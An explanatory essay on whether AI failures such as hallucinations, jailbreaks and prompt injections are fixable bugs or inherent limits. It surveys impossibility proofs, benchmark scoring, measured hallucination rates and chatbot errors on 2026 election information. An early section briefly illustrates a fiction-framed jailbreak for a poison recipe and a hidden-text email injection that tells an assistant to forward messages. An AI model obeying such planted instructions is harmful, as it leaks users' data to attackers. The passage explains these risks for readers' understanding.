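# Fixable bug or inherent limit: how the classification of AI failures affects liability, disclosure, deployment and investor claims

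## What it means to call an AI failure a bug or a limit

A chatbot may invent a fact, or an AI assistant may obey an instruction that a stranger planted in an email. People who have to respond to such failures tend to classify them as fixable bugs or inherent limits. A fixable bug is one the maker can remove by changing the system, without giving up the system's purpose. An inherent limit remains, at some rate, in every system of a given kind, whatever the maker does. Courts, regulators and investors have reason to treat the two very differently, although the technical evidence is often consistent with either label.

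If a lawyer asks a chatbot for a precedent and it cites a judgment that no court ever gave, the company behind it might call the error a bug that the next version will fix, or a limit of all such models, which occasionally produce false citations. Neither description reliably helps the company. A court that thought the error was a bug would ask why the company had not fixed it sooner. If all such models make the error, the court would have to tell a product "defect" from "expected behavior", a difficulty that the lawyer Henrique Fabretti Moraes raised in an opinion piece for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A regulator could order the company to fix a bug, but an inherent limit is a reason to keep the chatbot out of legal work altogether. The policy institute Chatham House advised governments in 2023 to give AI's failures extra weight when its "growing pains" look like inherent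 limitations. An investor would hold the company to a promised fix, and would count an inherent limit as a lasting cost of the business.

### Four kinds of failure

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact, such as the invented precedent. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives another example. OpenAI staff asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, an OpenAI researcher, and got three different titles, all wrong.

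An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies it. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) mentions software-generated makeup patterns that fool face-detection systems. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block. For example, a user who cannot get a recipe for poison might ask for a scene in a novel where a chemist dictates one. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. An email might contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the recipient's last ten messages to an outside address, and an assistant that summarises the inbox could carry it out.

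Hallucinations occur in answers to innocent questions, whereas adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injections normally need an attacker, who can keep trying until something works. An error rate measured in ordinary use is therefore a poor guide to how well a system will resist attack.

### Why nobody can point to the faulty line

A language model computes how likely each possible word is to come next in a text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run huge amounts of text through a very large set of adjustable numbers and change the numbers little by little until the predictions improve. As OpenAI explains, nobody labels the sentences in that text as true or false, so the model learns things that follow a pattern, such as spelling, but not things that don't, such as a stranger's birthday. In a later stage, people rate the model's answers, and developers adjust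 the numbers to favour the kinds of answers they rated highly. Li, Yi and Chen (2026) object in *Accuracy paradox* that this second stage rewards answers that sound agreeable and persuasive, even though true answers may be neither.

In ordinary software, a fault is in particular lines of code, and a programmer can read them, work out what went wrong and correct them. Boyd Kane's essay *Why your boss isn't worried about AI* (2025) explains why this experience misleads people about language models. Most of a model's behaviour comes from its training data, and one popular dataset, FineWeb, contains about 11.25 trillion words, which would take a person more than 85,000 years to read at 250 words a minute. When a chatbot invents a case, no single document caused the error. Its developers can retrain it on more text, or on more carefully chosen text, and check that it no longer invents the case.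 But the check covers only the prompts they tried, and a different wording may bring the case back. Kane acknowledges that researchers can partly explain what happens inside a model.

However, much of an AI product is still ordinary software. Shah et al. (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, classified 385 faults in AI agents, systems in which a language model carries out tasks over many steps. They attribute the difference between these faults and those in traditional software to what agents have to do, such as tracking their own state and calling outside tools. If the lawyer's chatbot made up a case because its connection to a court database had failed, an engineer could find and fix the connection. The lawyer sees only the false citation and cannot tell this failure from a fault in the model.

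### Four questions inside "is it fixable?"

People who argue over whether a failure is fixable are often answering different questions. One is whether the maker can stop this instance. It nearly always can, here by blocking the invented case by name. A change that stops one reported failure is called a patch.

It is harder to tell whether the maker can stop the whole class of failures. That takes a general fix, a change that also prevents failures nobody has reported. Checking every citation against a database of real judgments, and printing only those found there, would come close to a general fix for invented cases. It would not catch a real case cited for something the judge never held, an error that Li and colleagues list separately as misattribution. A company can therefore truthfully announce that it has fixed invented citations while lawyers go on finding false statements about the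 law. Whether a failure counts as fixed depends largely on how broadly the speaker defines the class.

Another consideration is whether the maker can get the error rate low enough for the intended use. Li and colleagues argue that an error rate of even 0.1% or 0.2% causes serious trouble in law or medicine, because users cannot tell which answers are wrong. Errors matter less in marketing. Shane Orlick, president of Jasper, which sells AI writing tools, told O'Brien (2023), in *Tech experts are starting to doubt...*, that hallucinations were "an added bonus" because customers got ideas from them.

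Finally, lowering the rate of false answers may make a model less useful. The obvious way to lower it is to have the model abstain more often, by declining to answer or saying that it does not know. OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Errors fell by 49 percentage points and correct answers by only two, which suggests that the newer model mostly declined questions that the older one would have got wrong. That is a good trade-off on this test, but users of the newer model get no answer to about half of their questions, and when it does answer, it is still wrong slightly more often than right.

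### Grades of "inherent"

"Inherent" is just as loose. People use it for claims ranging from a mathematical theorem to the observation that nobody has managed a repair yet, and each kind of claim needs different evidence.

Only a proof can establish that no system could avoid a failure, and the proof has to be about that specific failure. Moraes relies on a proof that no language model can learn every computable function, so each must go wrong on some inputs. OpenAI also accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could determine, but it denies that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain. Both statements can be true, since proving that a system cannot always be right does not by itself prove that it must sometimes assert a falsehood.

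Raji and colleagues describe a related case, in which the task makes no sense. They call it conceptually impossible to infer "criminality" from a face because the two have no plausible connection, so a better model would not help. Their evidence is scientific and philosophical criticism, and they admit that such arguments can depend on disputed premises.

**A consequence of present training or architecture.** This claim needs a causal explanation and an experiment in which changing the suspected cause reduces the failure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's article, attributes much of the problem to how tests are scored. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while one that says "I don't know" has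 none. Vempala (2025), in a talk of the same title, proposes deducting points for errors. If the penalty is *k* points and the model has probability *p* of being right, a guess earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* > *k*/(1 + *k*). With *k* = 1, a model scores best by answering only when it is more likely right than wrong, whereas with *k* = 0, the usual practice, it scores best by always guessing.

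Li and colleagues attribute hallucination to a deeper cause, next-word prediction itself. They think a model trained only on true statements could still recombine them into false ones, such as an invented academic reference that lists real scholars and a real journal. To settle the question, researchers could train the same architecture under the changed scoring and measure how often it still hallucinates. A rate near zero would show that the architecture was not the obstacle.

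**Removable only with a loss of usefulness that nobody will accept.** A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would never hallucinate, but nobody would buy it. To place a failure in this grade, one has to measure how much usefulness is lost with each reduction in the failure, and then show that people won't accept that loss. Whether they accept it depends on people and markets, so it can change. It also depends on who is asked, because a maker may reject a loss that an injured customer would think trivial.

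Makers can also overlook cheaper remedies outside the faulty part. Raji and colleagues discuss the 2014 recall of a Nest Labs smoke and carbon monoxide detector that users could silence with a wave of the hand. Its sensor sometimes mistook other movements for a wave. No sensor recognises waves with complete accuracy, so this fault could not be eliminated, but they still class the detector as an engineering failure because it had no failsafe to prevent users from silencing the alarm by accident. The maker could have designed the product around the sensor's limit.

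The evidence that a failure is **merely unsolved so far** is a record of serious attempts to fix it that did not work. Such a record goes out of date quickly, and both sceptics and optimists have misjudged how soon a failure would be fixed. Chatham House listed self-driving cars among AI's persistent failures in 2023, noting that nobody had deployed them at scale and that they went wrong in unfamiliar road conditions. By 2025 Waymo was carrying paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in India in June 2023 that hallucination would be much less of a problem within "a year and a half, two years", and that people would no longer be talking about it by then. In September 2025 OpenAI reported lower rates but still called hallucinations "a fundamental challenge for all large language models".

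### Bender and the developers

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told O'Brien that the problem "isn't fixable" and lies "in the mismatch between the technology and the proposed use cases", not in the model itself. She says a language model only makes up plausible text, and any correct text is correct by chance. Tuning can make it right more often, but she expects the remaining errors to be in obscure places where readers are least likely to notice them. She made a similar point about fairness in an interview with Northeastern University, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, where she said that building a system for all situations is impossible, unlike building one for a specific use.

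"By chance" is hard to defend as a description of how current models get answers right. A correct guess at a birthday is right by chance, but OpenAI reports that some models get close to 100% on simple factual tests, which chance does not explain. Her point about mismatch does not depend on that description, though. Invented content that would embarrass a lawyer pleases Orlick's marketing customers, so it is at least odd to call invention a defect of the model regardless of use. Her point also suggests a remedy other than retraining, which is to stop selling the model for uses it does not suit.

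Developers mostly expect the hallucination rate to keep falling, but few promise zero. Daniela Amodei, president of Anthropic, told O'Brien in 2023 that there would be "some rate" of error in a system that predicts the next word. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that year that whether the problem was solvable was "a matter of intense debate", KION reported. OpenAI took a more definite position in 2025, that hallucinations are not inevitable, but some readers have understood the opposite. The headline of heise online's news report *OpenAI Paper* calls hallucinations apparently unavoidable, and Illinois Tech's library guide *Hallucinations are inherent to AI* cites the OpenAI research in telling students that they are inevitable. These readers confuse the pretrained model with the finished product. Vempala holds that a pretrained model must hallucinate on content that it cannot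 sort into valid and invalid. The product that a customer uses has had further training and may have learned to abstain, so the pretrained model's limit does not automatically apply to it.

### Harms that better accuracy leaves in place

Li, Yi and Chen think both camps focus too much on accuracy. Their list of hallucinations includes flattery, oversimplification and "consensus illusion", where a model presents one side of a live dispute as settled. An answer can have any of these faults without containing a false sentence. They also describe an "accuracy paradox", in which people check a model less as it gets better, and the errors that remain do more damage.

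The paradox is possible, but only if users check much less. Suppose 2% of answers are wrong, and careful users check nine answers in ten and catch every error they check. Errors then slip through in 0.2% of answers. If the error rate falls to 0.2% and users stop checking entirely, the same share slips through. If they still checked half of the answers, only 0.1% would. Whether people actually stop checking that quickly is an empirical question. Separately, if "hallucination" is stretched to cover flattery and one-sidedness, no test of factual accuracy could show that a maker had fixed it.

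Incident records support their wider point. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, drew on more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found six ways AI causes harm, only one of which is malfunction. In others, people fail to supervise a system properly or install a working system where its normal operation hurts someone, and better performance does not address either problem.

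### "Glitch" and "bug"

Meredith Broussard, a data journalist at New York University, told Corbyn in *Bias between the zeroes and ones* (2023) that she objects to the word "glitch" because it "suggests something temporary that can be easily fixed". Her example is mortgage software that was 40–80% more likely to turn down borrowers of colour than white borrowers. Its makers had trained it on past lending decisions, and American lenders have a long history of discrimination. Broussard says "there isn't better data" in this case, so the usual advice to find some doesn't help. Raji and colleagues make a similar point about software that predicts crime. They call such tasks practically impossible because an accurate record of when and where crimes occur does not exist and never will.

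The sociologist Ruha Benjamin goes further and treats a glitch as evidence of whose knowledge the programmers had in mind when they decided what the software should get right. In *Default Discrimination*, a chapter of *Race After Technology*, Benjamin (2019) describes a driver in Brooklyn whom Google Maps directed to "Malcolm Ten Boulevard" because it had read the X in Malcolm X as a Roman numeral. Getting software to read Roman numerals had been difficult, so in a narrow technical sense it was working well. Google could patch the street name in minutes, but that would not address Benjamin's complaint about whose knowledge the programmers had considered.

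A fault with social causes may be beyond the engineering team's power to fix but within the power of a lender or a legislature, so it would be a mistake to classify these cases as inherent limits. Broussard herself recommends auditing algorithms and declining to use some of them. Tech Policy Press' *Getting Beyond Minimizing Harms of Algorithmic Systems* considers possible sources of the problem in Amazon's recruitment algorithm, including the training data, the decision to use that type of algorithm, and the marginal position of women in the technology industry. Each diagnosis calls for a different repair, and only some repairs involve changing the software.

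Opinions of the word "bug" are more mixed. In a passage quoted in a University of Vermont text, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wanted programmers to say "error" instead, because "bug" suggests an insect that crept in by itself, while "error" puts the blame on the programmer. In *More Than a Glitch*, Broussard calls a passing fault a glitch and reserves "bug" for a substantial one that deserves attention. Widder and Le Goues (2024), in *What Is a 'Bug'?*, want people to use the word more widely because it carries moral weight with engineers. They point to delivery robots in Pittsburgh that waited on kerb ramps for the crossing signal to change and left wheelchair users stranded in the traffic lane. They insist that this was a bug, even though nothing in the software had crashed.

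## Hallucination: what the proofs show and what the measurements show

Researchers have published several proofs about hallucination since 2023, and both sides of the debate over whether it can be fixed cite them. Some show that every model must be wrong about something. Others estimate how often a model that has only been pretrained will make up certain kinds of facts. None gives the error rate of a product that a lawyer or a voter might use, which can only be found by testing.

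### Every model errs somewhere

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as a computable function, meaning a program that returns some text for any prompt. A "ground truth" assigns exactly one correct answer to every possible prompt. Under the paper's definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it answers at least one prompt differently from the ground truth. The paper asks whether any training procedure could produce a model that matches whatever ground truth it is trained on.

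Their proof that none can uses diagonalisation, a technique that Georg Cantor devised in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Write all the models of some kind in a numbered list, counting each stage of training as a separate model. (Every existing model belongs to such a list, because they all finish their computations in a time that grows only polynomially with the length of the prompt.) Write all possible prompts in a second list. Now draw a table of every model's answer to every prompt, go down its diagonal, and define the correct answer to be whatever the model in that row did not say. With three models and yes-or-no answers, it might look like this:

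| | Prompt 0 | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 1 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Ground truth | no | yes | no |

Model 0 is wrong on prompt 0, model 1 on prompt 1, and so on down the list, so no model on the list matches this ground truth. If answers can be longer than yes or no, one can instead choose a correct answer for each prompt that differs from the answers of *all* the models up to that row. Each model then makes infinitely many errors. Model 5, for example, is wrong on prompt 5 and every later prompt. A list can contain just one model, so the result covers every computable model, whatever its architecture or training data.

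Therefore, no model can eliminate its hallucinations by checking its own work. But Xu and colleagues say that their main theorem does not apply to a model that uses a database, a search engine or a calculator, because such a model gets information about the truth from a source other than training examples. They also accept that a model can say "I don't know" any number of times. It becomes vulnerable only when it answers a question outside its training data, because one can then construct a world in which that answer is wrong.

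The construction also prevents the theorem from showing how often errors occur. The proof defines the ground truth after the models, so as to contradict them, and that ground truth need not match actual facts such as who won a lawsuit. The theorem also counts prompts regardless of how often people type them, so a model that errs on infinitely many prompts might be wrong once in a trillion questions or nearly every time. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their work offers little insight into probabilities and does not explain hallucinations on problems a model has the computing power to solve. The invented precedent is one of those hallucinations, since looking up a case takes very little computation.

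The paper is more useful on tasks that really are too big. Listing every 50-character string in a two-letter alphabet means writing out more than a quadrillion strings, and more layers or training data will not make that feasible. Even then, a model could respond that it cannot complete the list.

People have nevertheless come to treat the theorem as a practical finding. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) repeats the description of hallucination as an "innate limitation" and concludes that developers should aim to reduce and manage it rather than eliminate it. That may be sensible advice, but a developer would need to know the hallucination rate to act on it.

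### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal proof but deny that it matters in practice. An infinite set can have a tiny probability. If you toss a coin until it lands heads, infinitely many possible outcomes take more than 20 tosses, but their combined probability is about one in a million.

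They replace the count of bad prompts with a hallucination probability, the chance that a model's answer to a randomly drawn prompt falls outside the set of acceptable answers. They then prove that, for any ground truth and any distribution of prompts, a training procedure can push this probability below any chosen level above zero, given enough data. The procedure in the proof is a "rote memoriser" that stores every training prompt with its answer and returns a blank for anything else. Prompts above some length are rare enough to ignore, and with enough examples the store will contain nearly all the shorter prompts that people send.

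The proof assumes that every answer in the training data is acceptable and that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training prompts. It also needs an enormous amount of data, which grows exponentially with prompt length. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space allows more than 10^28 possible prompts of 20 characters or fewer. Suzuki and colleagues do not propose building the memoriser, but argue that if hallucination is a problem in practice, it should be attributed to the data or the algorithm rather than to the diagonal argument. On this view, the diagonal proof gives no reason to think that hallucination rates will stop falling at any particular level, though their own proof also gives no reason to expect that a real developer can reach a low one.

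In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025), Bowen Xu objects to the diagonal proof because real prompts have a maximum length, which makes their number finite, and because a question usually has many acceptable answers. He also objects to the reply, because it assumes that the future will resemble the training data. He calls this the closed-world assumption and thinks it is false for any system that has to deal with new situations. He illustrates this with Bertrand Russell's turkey, which the farmer feeds at the same hour every day until he kills it.

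On this view, hallucinations come in two types. If a model contradicts its training data, developers can in principle correct the error. If it wrongly extends a pattern to a new case, no finite amount of data can rule out further errors of that kind. A second model that screens the first one's answers has the same problem, because it also has to judge cases that were not in its training data. Bowen Xu does not think abstention solves the problem either, because nobody wants a system that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself, but answers "I don't know" when asked for 1 × 2.

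That last argument is incomplete, because a model can answer the new questions it is confident about, as it should be about 1 × 2, and decline the rest. But the open-world argument also applies to confidence, since a model can be sure of a pattern that no longer holds. Any system that generalises will therefore make some confident errors. The argument does not establish how many, and it applies equally to human experts.

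### Facts that appear only once

Some facts follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer them from any amount of other text. The example in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) is whether Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. The paper estimates how often a pretrained model will make up such facts.

Their estimate depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days they give a 30% chance of rain. Roughly, a language model is calibrated in their sense if the statements it generates with a given probability appear in real text about that often. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration because it rewards them for predicting text well.

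Suppose a developer collects a million statements of people's birthdays, and 200,000 of them appear only once. The chance that the next statement will be new to the developer is about 20%, the share that appeared once, according to a statistical estimate by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. A calibrated model imitates its source, so about 20% of the birthday statements it produces will also be new. It has no information about the right dates, and each person has 364 possible wrong ones, so nearly all of these new statements will be false.

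To prove this, Kalai and Vempala assume that the training text contains no errors, that the model generates text without a prompt, and that the training text gives no indication of which unseen statements are more likely to be true. They argue that real conditions would tend to increase hallucination. But the result covers only arbitrary facts that appear once. They see no statistical reason for a model to invent references to books and articles, which usually appear in many places, or to get arithmetic wrong. The same should hold for well-known court judgments, which other judgments and textbooks cite repeatedly. When a chatbot makes one of these errors, the cause must be something else, such as a model too small to store all its training text, and the maker may be able to remove that cause. Despite their paper's title, Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable,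 because training after pretraining can reduce it, although this also makes the model less well calibrated.

OpenAI's 2025 paper, which they wrote with two colleagues, extends the result to errors of every kind by comparing two tasks. One is generating text. The other is a quiz, "Is-It-Valid", in which half of the items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. The model takes the quiz by accepting any statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. The paper proves that

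err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the pretrained model generates an error, and err_iiv is the share of quiz items that it misclassifies. |V| is the number of valid statements, and |E| is the number of plausible errors. A statement counts as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and their total probability in the training distribution.

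The inequality follows from looking at the two ways to fail the quiz:

1. The model accepts an error. It must have given that error a probability above 1/|E|. If it accepts a tenth of all errors, it therefore generates those errors more than a tenth of the time.
2. The model rejects a valid statement. The share of valid statements that it rejects differs by at most δ from the total probability it gives to everything below the cut-off. Part of that probability belongs to errors. The rest belongs to valid statements that each have a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they have at most |V|/|E|.

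The two failure rates add up to 2·err_iiv, because each kind of item makes up half of the quiz. This sum is at most err + |V|/|E| + δ, which is the bound rearranged. For example, each birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%. If the model misclassifies 10% of the quiz and δ is 1%, it must generate errors at least about 18.5% of the time.

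For birthdays, the paper derives the earlier rule again. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, one should expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of them. The full theorem subtracts some small terms, which lowers the guaranteed minimum to about 18% with 100 million training examples and perfect calibration. The paper also describes a calibrated procedure with an error rate close to 20%, so the bound could not be much higher.

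The same bound covers errors with quite different causes. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, the model DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" ten times in a row, although the correct answer is 1. Counting letters follows a simple rule, so the fault lay in the model. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out letter by letter before answering, counts reliably. A maker could fix the miscounting by building a better model, but even a better model could not work out a stranger's birthday. The most its maker could do is get it to look the date up or answer "I don't know."

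Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. In Kalai and Vempala's framework, they find that this helps only if the model also stops innovating, their term for producing statements absent from its training data. A model that never innovates never hallucinates, because everything in the training data is assumed to be true. A model that does innovate will almost certainly hallucinate, and more training data alone does not change that. The result depends heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That assumption is reasonable for birthdays but not for sums or anything else a model can work out, so the theorem does not show that every original answer is a guess.

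### Paying models to abstain

The bounds apply to pretrained models. To discourage the hallucinations that remain after later training, OpenAI's paper proposes Vempala's penalty rule in reverse. The tester chooses a confidence threshold *t*, tells the model the threshold, and deducts *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns nothing.

At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives 2 by mistake, but its own formula gives 3.) At 60% confidence, answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. At 75% answering breaks even, and at 90% its expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so the model should answer.

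Ordinary right-or-wrong grading is the case *t* = 0, with no penalty. Suppose two models take a 100-question test. Each can answer 60 questions correctly, and its best guess on each of the other 40 has a 10% chance of being right. If one model abstains on those 40, it scores 60. If the other guesses, it scores 64 on average, so it ranks higher despite giving an average of 36 false answers. With the 3-point penalty, the guesser's average score falls to 64 − 108 = −44, while the other model still scores 60.

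OpenAI's researchers checked ten widely used tests and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fairly good answer containing a hallucination. The researchers argue that adding a few specialised hallucination tests will not help while the main ones reward guessing. They also want each test to state how confident a model should be before it answers, as some school exams do when they deduct marks for wrong answers, so that developers don't have to guess how cautious to make the model.

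This account of the incentives is convincing, but the paper reports no retraining experiment to test it. The scoring also doesn't prevent confident errors, because a model that assigns 95% confidence to a false answer will still give it at any threshold below 0.95. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because ordinary grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

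According to OpenAI's summary, even a small model can recognize when to abstain, contrary to the common assumption that this takes a very capable one. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can say so when asked a question in Māori, but a model with some knowledge of the language has more difficulty determining whether it has enough to answer.

### The cost in breadth

A model can also avoid errors by keeping to a narrow range of safe statements. In 2024, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proposed a mathematical model of this, which other theorists have since extended. An opponent secretly picks a language (a set of strings) from a known collection and reveals its strings one at a time. At each step, an algorithm has to produce an unrevealed string from that language. It succeeds if, after some finite number of steps, it never makes another mistake.

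Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm can do this for every countable collection of languages, meaning one that can be numbered first, second, third and so on. This was surprising because earlier theorists had shown that it is often impossible to work out which language the opponent picked. However, their algorithm might produce only a vanishing fraction of the language. Kleinberg and Fan Wei later found an algorithm that covers at least half of it, which is the most any algorithm can guarantee, since the opponent may reveal the other half first. OpenAI's paper cites related results showing that, for many classes of language, any model that goes beyond its training data either produces some invalid strings or misses part of the valid range.

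In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) let the algorithm keep making mistakes forever and limit only the fraction of steps on which it makes them. For any error rate above zero, they construct a collection on which an algorithm can achieve that rate but no lower one. If the rate is 10%, for instance, no algorithm can achieve 9%. They also construct collections for which both the error rate and the breadth have fixed limits, so accepting more errors does not increase the breadth. For one collection, the opponent can stop any algorithm from ever producing a correct string.

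These are the only theorems here in which a particular error rate is unavoidable, so they are the closest mathematics comes to what a regulator might understand as an inherent limit. But the fixed rates arise only for uncountable collections of languages. Any collection of languages that computer programs can recognise is countable, because the programs can be numbered, and Panigrahi and colleagues confirm that for countable collections an algorithm can eventually stop making errors. The algorithm in this model also cannot abstain, and nobody tells it when it is wrong. It is an open question whether the facts people ask chatbots about resemble any of the difficult collections.

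### One paper, opposite headlines

OpenAI's paper says that "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", which are models that have had only pretraining. It proves this with a deliberately simple system that answers questions using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and never hallucinates because it says "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's summary goes further and lists "Hallucinations are inevitable" as a misconception.

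heise online's headline gave the opposite message. A hurried reader could get that impression from the mathematics, which consists largely of minimum error rates, and from OpenAI's remark that accuracy will never reach 100%. The misreading has precedents. Suzuki and colleagues complain that a journalist had used such results to say that hallucinations "can't be stopped". A year after OpenAI's paper, Voss (2026), in *LLM Hallucinations Proven Impossible to Fully Eliminate*, called hallucination "not a fixable bug" and cited a 2025 proof about "current LLM architectures". None of the proofs above has that form. They hold for any architecture, old or new, and none of them shows that a finished product with a database and permission to abstain must hallucinate.

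OpenAI's position is logically correct, but it establishes less than the slogan suggests. A database with a calculator could not replace a chatbot. The example doesn't show that a model can answer a wide range of questions and still almost never assert something false, which is the claim that matters commercially.

### Measured rates in late 2026

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models independently, comes closest to measuring this. It asks hard factual questions in fields including law, health and software engineering. It reports accuracy, the share of all questions that a model gets right, and a net score from −100 to 100, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones and does not penalise refusals. The net score is therefore OpenAI's scheme with a threshold of 0.5. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the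 questions that the model did *not* get right, so it measures how often a model that lacks the answer gives a false one anyway.

In the results from around the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, at 68%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and Fable 5.1 was third with 46.

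These figures imply how often each model declined or only partly answered a question. Fable 5.1 did so on about 10% of the questions and got about 22% wrong. When it did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about two-thirds of the time. Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and declined or partly answered about 37%. Argon got at most 4% wrong, but its net score was no higher than Fable 5.1's, so it must have got fewer than half right and declined or partly answered about half or more.

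Which of these models is more reliable depends on the price of an error. Applying OpenAI's penalties to the estimated shares gives roughly these scores:

| Threshold *t* | Penalty per wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 2 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −130 | 18 |

Fable 5.1 scores highest only when errors carry no penalty. The comparison is a little unfair, because a model told about a penalty of 9 might abstain more often. Still, it suggests that a developer can reduce wrong answers on hard questions to about one in twenty, if users accept getting no full answer to more than a third of those questions.

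A low hallucination rate means little without the model's accuracy. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page from September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. It is tiny by current standards and cannot store many facts, so it presumably declined most of the questions, like OpenAI's model with no knowledge of Māori.

Models also sometimes get easy questions wrong. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which measures how often models answer easy questions correctly on every attempt. The best model scored 92.4%. This standard is much stricter than average accuracy. A model with a 0.1% chance of error on each attempt would answer a question correctly 100 times in a row only about 90% of the time. For a company that answers the same customer question thousands of times a day, this kind of consistency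 may be more relevant than average accuracy.

### Chatbots and the 2026 midterms

Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of what chatbots tell voters. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that by late October the researchers had analysed 151,872 answers from seven AI services across 63 closely fought races.

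In the October data, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. These figures come from Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's reporting. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or out of date one time in three, Microsoft Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. For one Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

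Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive (McQue 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR). The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

Some of these errors are not hallucinations in the strict sense. Bowen Xu, for example, would class an out-of-date deadline as old knowledge, not invention. The proofs don't explain the errors either, because registration deadlines are on official websites, so a chatbot does not have to guess them from something it saw once in training. The researchers found that accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question, and Claude and Copilot accounted for three-quarters of the clear errors. If one company's product is wrong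 a third of the time and another's a tenth of the time on the same subject, the maker of the worse product could probably remove most of its errors.

The rate also depends on what the graders count as errors. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies online extremism and disinformation, ran its own test in September. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) classed 29% of the answers to general questions in English as incomplete, inaccurate or out of date, about twice the nonprofit's figure. More than half of those were only incomplete or unclear. ISD judged that 12% of the answers could seriously mislead a voter. Two answers from the model Muse Spark put Election Day on November 4, a day late.

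### How far rates have fallen

The improvement since 2023 is hard to express as one figure, because testers have changed their questions as models improved. The longest roughly like-for-like comparison covers only a year. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced its test in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above zero, giving barely more right answers than wrong ones. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with 13 points and that only four of the 40 models tested had a positive score. A year later, the best score was 54. Artificial Analysis had meanwhile removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the real gain was probably larger.

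Longer-term comparisons are only rough. In January 2024 about 50 experts, including election officials and journalists, put common questions from voters to five leading models and rated half of the answers inaccurate, as the organisers recalled in the Las Vegas Sun's *AI doesn't have all the answers*. Compared with that result, the 13.9% rate in October 2026 would be a fall of almost three-quarters. But the two studies used different questions and graders, and the 2024 test reached the models through developer interfaces, whose answers can differ from those the public sees. The downward direction is clear enough, but nobody could responsibly extend the trend to a date when the rate reaches zero, and the proofs don't identify a level at which it has to stop falling.

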